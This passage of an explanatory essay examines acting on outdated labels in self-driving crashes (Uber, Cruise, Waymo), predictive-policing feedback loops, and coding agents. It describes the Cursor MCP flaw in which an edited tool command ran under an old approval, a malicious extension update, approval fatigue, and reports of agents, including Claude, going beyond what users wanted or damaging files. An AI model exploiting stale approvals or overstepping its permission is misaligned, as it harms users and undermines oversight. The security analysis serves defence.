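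After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed action suppression. Uber itself then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

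Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing 5th Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Cruise (2024) released an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

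Exponent found that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which was the last moment when braking could have prevented it. Human drivers need at least 1.1 seconds on average to react even to a hazard they expect.

The Cruise car dragged the woman because its software gave the collision the wrong label. When the car detected a collision, the software used its most recent tracking of nearby objects to estimate which side had been hit. It had correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, but the tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Just before the Cruise car reached her, its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

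After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software had labelled this one a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane, a response meant to take a damaged car out of moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the place as a suitable stop. Exponent called the side-impact label the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. The software was also wrong about where the woman was. Whether it still classified her as a pedestrian made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as a person.

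The car's own data contained several signs that the label was wrong:

- A quarter of a second before contact, the software began to brake because it had detected something occupying the space ahead.
- Just under a quarter of a second after contact, the left front wheel ran over the woman, which set off the anti-lock brakes.
- A wide-angle camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs from the moment of contact until the car finally stopped.
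- At 3.8 seconds the traction control activated, because she was physically resisting the car's movement.
- At 5.8 seconds the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels, so the software classed the car as faulty and ordered an immediate stop.

The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after contact. A monitor for mechanical and software faults ordered the stop; the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. It had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, so it had no object to place beneath the vehicle. The software diagnosed a fault from the wheel data and did not use the data to reassess the collision. The public part of Exponent's analysis describes no step in which the software re-estimated the side of impact after the manoeuvre began, although redactions cover much of the account of those seconds.

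All of these signals came within seconds of a collision with a person, and together they were strong evidence that she was still in contact with the car. Most of them could have had another cause individually. Anti-lock brakes, for example, also activate on a slippery road. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would not have needed to know which side of the car had been hit.

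The Cruise failure partly resembles the one in Tempe, because the Cruise software also lost track of a person at the critical moment. It had followed her for half a minute, but stopped tracking her just as something appeared in front of the car. If it had kept using her last known position and direction to estimate where she might be, it would have had a basis for classifying the object ahead as possibly her.

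### Cruise's own account and the recall

Cruise's staff also held on to an early version of events. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong. The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from other records that the car had moved, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Yet Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise continued to give the media and the public incomplete facts and video after it had the full video. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

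California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all 950 recalled copies of the software had the defect. An NHTSA summary quotes Cruise's warning that the fault could arise after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground in the path".

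The remedy was a software update. NHTSA (2023) records that Cruise had already sent it to its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut its workforce by 24%, according to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

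### Keeping the history and revising the label

Uber's software might have done better if it had kept its labels longer, and Cruise's if it had dropped a label sooner. Designers can avoid choosing between these fixes by storing observations separately from the label. The software can then keep its observations whenever the label changes, and any new observation can still lead it to revise the label.

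A tracker, which is software that follows objects over time, can do this by storing a probability for each class instead of a single class. When a detection arrives, the tracker matches it to an existing object, usually by position, and updates its estimate of the object's position and velocity. It then adjusts the class probabilities, keeping the object's history even if the most probable class changes. It predicts a path for each plausible class, and the car plans for any path that is likely enough or dangerous enough to matter.

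The adjustment uses Bayes' rule. The tracker multiplies the probability of each class by the chance of the new observation if that class were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

P(class | observation) ∝ P(observation | class) × P(class)

Suppose a tracker detects an object in a traffic lane at night and classifies it as probably a vehicle. The object then moves sideways across the lane at walking pace, which vehicles rarely do.

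| | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of such movement in that class | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Product | 1.4% | 4% | 6% |
| Probability after | 12% | 35% | 53% |

One observation has made "pedestrian" the most probable class. Suppose the image classifier then labels the next image "vehicle", as it does for 60% of real vehicles and 20% of pedestrians and bicycles. The probability of "pedestrian" drops to 42%, but it is still the most probable class. Another observation of sideways movement then raises it to 80%. Uber's software would have switched to "vehicle" after the one vehicle-like image and started again without the object's history.

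This method has two weaknesses, and each resembles one of the accidents. First, a class whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, because updating only multiplies it. If a designer has in effect ruled out pedestrians away from crosswalks, no amount of evidence will change that, which is why Uber had to add that possibility as well as preserve the history. Second, the tracker can become overconfident. Successive images of the same scene tend to contain the same error, and a tracker that counts them as independent evidence can become nearly certain of a wrong class. It will then barely respond to contrary evidence, so the label is effectively fixed. Designers can limit this by giving repeated images less weight and by keeping every class's probability above a small minimum.

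Probabilities also let the software take into account how much harm each mistake could do. Suppose that Cruise's software had put the chance of a side impact at 80% and of a frontal one at 20%. If it kept only the label "side impact", the car would pull over, even though a 20% chance that a person is lying in front of it is ample reason to stay still. Staying still also gives the software time to collect more evidence, whereas moving may injure someone first.

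### Waymo and school buses

Recent investigations of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, concern the label for whether a stopped school bus has its warning signals on. This label can change within seconds, and drivers must not pass the bus while the signals are on. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a remote employee the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out. Five other vehicles passed it too, and nobody was hurt.

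The employee's answer was already wrong when given, so it had not gone stale. But as in San Francisco, one wrong judgement started a manoeuvre that continued despite plainly visible evidence that the judgement was wrong. The preliminary findings, as Land Line reports them, do not establish whether the car's software had identified the signals itself or could have overruled the employee.

The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, after which a Waymo car behaved differently from Cruise's. The car hit a child who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote employee called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road. Waymo's car moved after a person had reassessed the situation, although this collision was much easier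 to interpret than one with somebody trapped underneath.

Waymo finished installing a software fix for the school-bus problem on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. By January, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its performance had materially improved and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers.

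In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the error rate. The later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones because they cover more months of driving or a larger fleet, and the filing does not give the number of times the cars met a school bus before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so the cars may have failed to detect the signals, or may have detected them and acted on an earlier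 or mistaken judgement.

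## Predictive policing: when a label decides where evidence is collected

In Minab, Tempe and San Francisco, evidence against the wrong label existed in time but did not change the outcome. Predictive policing has a harder problem because the label determines where police look, so evidence against it may never be collected.

Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved, and sending police accordingly. The place-based kind starts from a theory in environmental criminology that crime clusters in some places more than others (summarised in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). Software ranks small areas by predicted risk, and police patrol the highest-ranked ones. The crimes they record there are then used to produce the next ranking.

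Suppose two districts have the same true crime rate, but the first starts with 10 recorded incidents and the second with 9. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds one more. After 100 days the first district has 110 recorded incidents and the second still has 9. Every new entry is true, but the patrol would also have found 100 incidents in the second district if it had gone there. An analyst who re-checks the "high-crime" label against the records will find more apparent support for it each day, although nobody has learned anything new about how the districts differ. This is confirmation bias in the behavioural sense, and it can occur without any prejudice among the officers or built into the code.

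### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a gentler version, in which both districts get patrols in proportion to their records. One officer covers districts A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on A's record and a black ball for each on B's. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
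2. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the colour drawn. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.

The share of red balls is the system's running estimate of A's share of crime. The model assumes, in the police's favor, that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go.

If the true rates are equal, the correct share is 50%. The share in the urn settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 10 red and 9 black balls, about two-thirds of runs end with A getting between 41% and 64% of patrols. With 1,000 and 900, nearly all end between 50% and 55%. A long record makes the outcome vary less between runs, but it also preserves the initial tilt, which further patrolling does not remove.

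If the rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate gains balls faster, which brings it more patrols and widens its lead until it eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where the correct split would be about 48 to 52. But this result concerns the very long run. By a rough calculation from large, equal starting records, the second district's record would have to grow about 30 billion-fold before it received 90% of patrols. With rates of 10% and 20%, 81-fold growth would be enough. The runaway is a practical danger where true rates differ substantially, or where patrols go only to the leader, as in the opening example.

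### Oakland

The urn model built on an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. To judge police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, they needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey that asked about drug use to estimate the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city.

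Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, at the time one of the largest American vendors, for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

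That run contained no feedback. In another run, they increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted locations grew steadily larger than in the original run.

The finding about targeting is stronger than the one about the loop, because it used real records and a real algorithm, while the loop depended on a 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. Their comparison also has weaknesses, since a national survey may not fit Oakland and a survey of drug use does not show where drugs are sold. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the article described the data in simplified language and that they were a version of the police department's crime reports.

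PredPol's defence was that it did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald of PredPol said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that such crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". PredPol thereby answered the charge that its product was doing in 2016 what the simulation did, but it also conceded the main point, that records which depend on where officers look are unsafe inputs.

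Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland estimates to test their urn model. They compared the area that had the most recorded incidents with the runner-up, and then with a randomly chosen area. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate how PredPol drops old incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, the top area came to receive all the patrols in both comparisons. Removing old records didn't prevent this, because the records that replaced them came from the same patrols.

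### Incidents that residents report

Victims or witnesses report about 80% of recorded crime, and police on the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A resident can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these reports partly break the loop between where police patrol and where crime is recorded.

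The urn model indicates by how much. Let λ_A and λ_B be the true rates, *w_d* the weight of police discoveries in the record and *w_r* the weight of residents' reports. The share *x* of patrols going to A settles where it reproduces itself:

x / (1 − x) = λ_A·(w_d·x + w_r) / [λ_B·(w_d·(1 − x) + w_r)]

Without reports, *w_r* is zero and x / (1 − x) cancels from both sides. If the rates differ, no split between the districts is stable, and one district eventually ends up with the whole share. If the rates are equal, every split is stable, so early chance events determine which one results. If reports have any weight, there is a single balance point, and the starting record doesn't affect the long-run split.

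The table gives the top area's share of patrols in the two Oakland comparisons. The last two rows are calculations from the equation.

| Records used | Against the runner-up | Against a random area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Police discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports weighted equally | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Discoveries are 6% of all records | 57.1% | 61.6% |

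Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it, but at 6% the remaining error is under one percentage point. Reports help less with drug offences, because buyers and sellers seldom call the police. The urn model may also understate the feedback in real software. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of data, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many resident reports.

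The equation also wrongly assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) explains that willingness to report varies from place to place and depends partly on whether people regard the police as legitimate. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a simulation built from survey data on victims in Bogotá. Predicted hot spots moved away from areas with high crime and low reporting towards areas where people reported more. Using residents' reports therefore replaces a feedback loop with a fixed distortion, which is less likely to escalate but no easier to see in the records.

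### The Los Angeles trial and a later deployment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims.

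The share of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm and days without it. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third on days with the algorithm. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled under the algorithm, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% with the algorithm and 14.9% without it.

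This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not noticeably change who got arrested in those months, but it does not show that either method was fair. The analysts may have shared any bias in the police records, and Brantingham and colleagues say their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were systematically biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders ran the study.

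The trial also could not detect a feedback loop that developed slowly, because it compared two methods that alternated within the same divisions. Crimes recorded on one method's days were available to the other, so if patrols had gradually distorted the records, both maps would have changed together.

But another study, by a team led by one of PredPol's founders, estimated that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

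Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2021) compared extra patrolling with none, which the Los Angeles trial could not do. In November 2019, an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people changed which crimes it used for its PredPol maps. The software kept producing the old version in the background, but officers no longer received it. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with boxes of similar predicted risk that they were never shown.

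Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and that the effect on traffic arrests fell disproportionately on Black people. The direction of the feedback loop thus depends on the type of crime. When patrols mainly deter crime, police record less of it and the label weakens, even if the area would be dangerous without patrols. The label strengthens when patrols mainly discover crime, because police then record more of it. Neither change reliably shows whether the original label was correct.

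### The loop without the algorithm

Ordinary crime mapping can produce the same loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, replayed crime records from Baltimore over 300 days in eight scenarios. They compared PredPol with hot-spot maps, which estimate the density of past crime. Patrols became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, six with maps based on one month of records, and three with maps based on at least a year of records. Longer records changed more slowly, as the urn model would predict.

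PredPol was nevertheless the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, and on average the fairest by most of the measures. The race of the over-policed neighbourhoods also varied. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. The simulation assumed that all crime was recorded and ignored deterrence, so it is better evidence about how the methods behave than about what Baltimore's police would have done.

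### Evidence that the label did not select

Checking crime records more often cannot expose an error caused by where police patrolled. To find that error, re-verification has to account for where the patrols went or use evidence that did not depend on them.

Ensign and colleagues' correction takes the first approach. After the officer finds an incident, the model draws a second ball and records the incident only if its colour differs from the first. Suppose district A gets 90 of 100 patrols, B gets 10, and each patrol finds one incident. The correction discards 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, leaving about 9 from each. A statistician could instead keep every incident and divide each district's count by its chance of a patrol, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B. Resident reports need no such discount because they did not depend on a patrol.

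With the correction, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares for Oakland. PredPol's predictions also fluctuated around the correct values, though widely. The correction filters the incidents entering the software and requires no change to the software.

Reweighting fails if a district has no chance of a patrol. In the opening example, officers never visit B, so its record stays at 9 and there is no new data to reweight. Reweighting also corrects only for how often officers visit. If they search harder in a district they believe is dangerous, or if residents report crime unevenly, the adjusted figures can still be wrong, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might then stop working.

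Random patrols supply the missing visits. Suppose the police in the opening example assign 10 of the 100 days at random, and five fall to each district. The patrols find 95 incidents in 95 visits to one district and 5 in 5 visits to the other, so the rates are the same even though the records end at 105 and 14. The random visits help only if analysts count incidents per visit or examine those visits separately. If they just add the results to the main record, the results from the other 90 patrols will outweigh them.

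The number of random visits an audit needs depends on how small a difference the police want to detect. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 10% chance of finding an incident from a 20% chance takes about 200 visits to each district. Telling 10% from 11% takes nearly 15,000, but an error that small would matter much less. Random visits also send some patrols where commanders expect little crime, which is a real loss if the label was right.

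Random visits work best if the officers do not know the label. Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more vigilant when they enter a predicted hot spot, which can raise the number of crimes they find there. Keeping officers unaware of how a location was chosen, as the Los Angeles trial did, limits this effect.

A survey can serve as an audit without patrols, and Lum and Isaac used one this way. Undelivered predictions, like those in Jabri's study, also provide evidence because they show what happens in places with the same label when nobody acts on it. An audit of the records alone is weaker. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas and flags mismatches, but cautions that a mismatch is not an estimate of missing crime. If police overlook the same offences in all the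 similar areas, this comparison will not find a mismatch.

PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks, where this problem hardly arises because a forecast does not determine which instruments are switched on. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) makes the contrast by quoting an earlier critic's remark that "you have seismographs everywhere".

### Use and law in 2025 and 2026

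*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and that PredPol's successor, Geolitica, passed its clients to the policing-technology company SoundThinking. It also finds that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded while prediction has moved into broader packages of police software. This shift makes the loop harder to study, because an outsider may not know which patrols followed a prediction.

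There is still little evidence that such tools work. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found six that met its strongest standard, a randomised field test that accounted for crime moving elsewhere. It also cites an analysis which found that about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched a reported crime. But a prediction also goes unmatched when a patrol prevents the crime, so this measure of accuracy has the same ambiguity as the records in Jabri's study.

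New projects are still starting. 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция*, a Ukrainian news article, reports that the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot in February 2026 to forecast crime and help place patrols. It also reports that the British government launched a national centre, PoliceAI, in June with £75 million over three years. The centre's remit is much wider than forecasting, but RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, includes predictive analytics among the possible uses.

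Legal limits apply mainly to particular places or kinds of prediction. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing in 2020. According to R Street, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals since February 2025, so the ban does not cover maps that rank places. In the United States, police use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026).

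Some American systems now direct searches of people rather than patrols of places. US Border Patrol units analyse financial records and other data to pick out drivers, whom local police then stop without suspecting a specific crime, according to 404 Media reporting described on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026. If officers search only the drivers the system selects, they cannot learn from those searches how often they would have found the same things by searching other drivers.

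## Coding and browser agents that check once and act later

Agents that write code or use the web often act on the result of an old check, even though a program can compare a file or web page with an earlier copy in a fraction of a second. When a user approves a tool once and the agent keeps running it, months can pass between the check and the use. In a browser, the gap is the few seconds an agent spends planning its next click.

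### An approval attached to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in language model. Programmers can connect it to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. A project's configuration file lists each tool's name and the command that starts it. Teams usually keep this file with the project's code, so one person's edit reaches everyone on the project.

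*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in how Cursor stored approvals. When a user first opened a project that contained a tool, Cursor asked for approval. It then stored the approval under the tool's name and never checked whether the tool's command still matched the one the user had seen. If someone later edited the command in the shared file, Cursor ran the new version without asking.

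The user may have judged the original command correctly, but Cursor then applied that judgement to a different command with the same name. TransUnion's terrorist alerts involved the same kind of mismatch.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 in its official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). An attacker needed permission to edit the shared project, or a way to write files on the user's computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 August 2025. Cursor's developers had learned of the problem on 16 July and released a fix, version 1.3, on 29 July. When Charikov and colleagues tested that version, any change to a tool's configuration, even an added space, brought up a new approval prompt.

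Other software had the same weakness. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, explains that standard MCP programs typically do not recheck a tool's full definition after a user approves it.

### Tying the approval to the contents

An editor can detect such changes by storing a cryptographic hash with each approval. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody has found two different files that share one. The editor hashes the configuration when the user approves it and again before each run. The tool runs if the two hashes match; otherwise the editor asks the user for approval again.

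*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends this method for MCP and cites older versions of the idea. Package managers, which install software libraries, record each library's hash so that they trust a library only if both its name and its contents match the record. Phones ask for permission again when an update changes the capabilities an app declares.

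In the formula for stale labels, binding an approval to a hash sets *r*, the rate of change, to zero for everything the hash covers, because a changed file loses its approval. It does not change *e*, the chance that the approval was wrong from the start. If the user approved a harmful command, its hash will match every time and the agent will keep running it.

A hash also detects changes only in the data it covers. If the configuration starts a script in another file, someone can rewrite the script without changing the configuration's hash. Similarly, the behaviour of a tool on a remote server can change while its description stays the same.

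Hashing the raw text also means that a stray space triggers a new prompt. Developers can avoid this by first converting the text to a canonical form, which standardises spacing and the order of fields. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, do this for single actions such as a payment or an email. Their system stores the action in canonical form, has the user's phone sign its hash, and then executes only the stored version. They compare this with European payment rules, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. Few agents work this way yet. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that runs agents, and in four of the eight whose behaviour they could measure, the action could still change after approval.

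### A browser extension that changed after years of good behaviour

Clean Master, a Chrome and Edge extension, worked normally for years and earned the marks "Featured" and "Verified", according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). In mid-2024 the group behind it, which researchers call ShadyPanda, released an update that turned it and four other extensions into malware. The browsers installed the update automatically.

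The five extensions had about 300,000 users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. The 4.3 million in the headline covers the group's whole campaign. The new version logged the websites people visited and downloaded further code every hour. Koi Security exposed the operation in December 2025, about a year and a half after the update. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide that it had removed the extensions identified as malicious from the Edge store (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*).

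The update made Clean Master's good label outdated as a judgement about the code, but the label may have been wrong about the publisher from the start. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, describes the years of normal operation as a strategy for building up users before the attack.

The formula for stale labels assumes that changes arrive at a constant rate, so it fits this case badly. An attacker chooses when to make a change, and gains more by waiting until many people trust the program. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence about software that its publisher can replace at any time than about a building or a patient.

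Comparing hashes would have marked the mid-2024 version as new, so the old label would not have carried over. The comparison would have been less useful after that, because code that an extension downloads every hour may not appear in the files the browser hashed. Someone would also have had to examine the new version. Most updates are harmless, so users who were asked about every one would soon click "yes" out of habit.

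### The cost of asking again

Security researchers call this habit approval fatigue. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These figures alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

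Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

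The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so developers may be more careful with their own files. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them. Part of the decline could also be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic used the results to support a change to its own product.

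Code review shows a similar trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the rise. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

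Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine no matter what the script contains.

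Clearer approval prompts may help. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers and raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98% by showing them the exact action instead of the agent's description of it. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so the benefit for human approvers is unknown.

### What developers do about approval fatigue

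Many users stop the prompts by storing a broad approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar interpreter. Such a rule has the same flaw as Cursor, because it approves the name "python" without checking the program that Python will run.

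A tool that learns from its users could also store their habit of approving actions without reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tool that ignored this advice would ask for approval least often on the actions users had stopped reading.

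*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys several ways developers can make agents ask users for approval less often. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Others run without prompts inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage only if someone has configured it correctly. Users can also write their own policies in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe a trial by Yan with 113 participants, in which such policies blocked less overreach by the agent than either user approval of each action or review by a model.

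Software can instead screen each action for risk and involve a person only when necessary. The May 2026 survey found no production system that did this. Anthropic had by then previewed something close to this, auto mode, and it released it to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting.

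In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without approval. A language model classifier checks riskier actions before they run. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Auto mode also suspends broad permission rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

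The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

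In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is a looser form of the fault in Cursor, in which approval for one action is taken to cover another. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

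### Pages that change before the click

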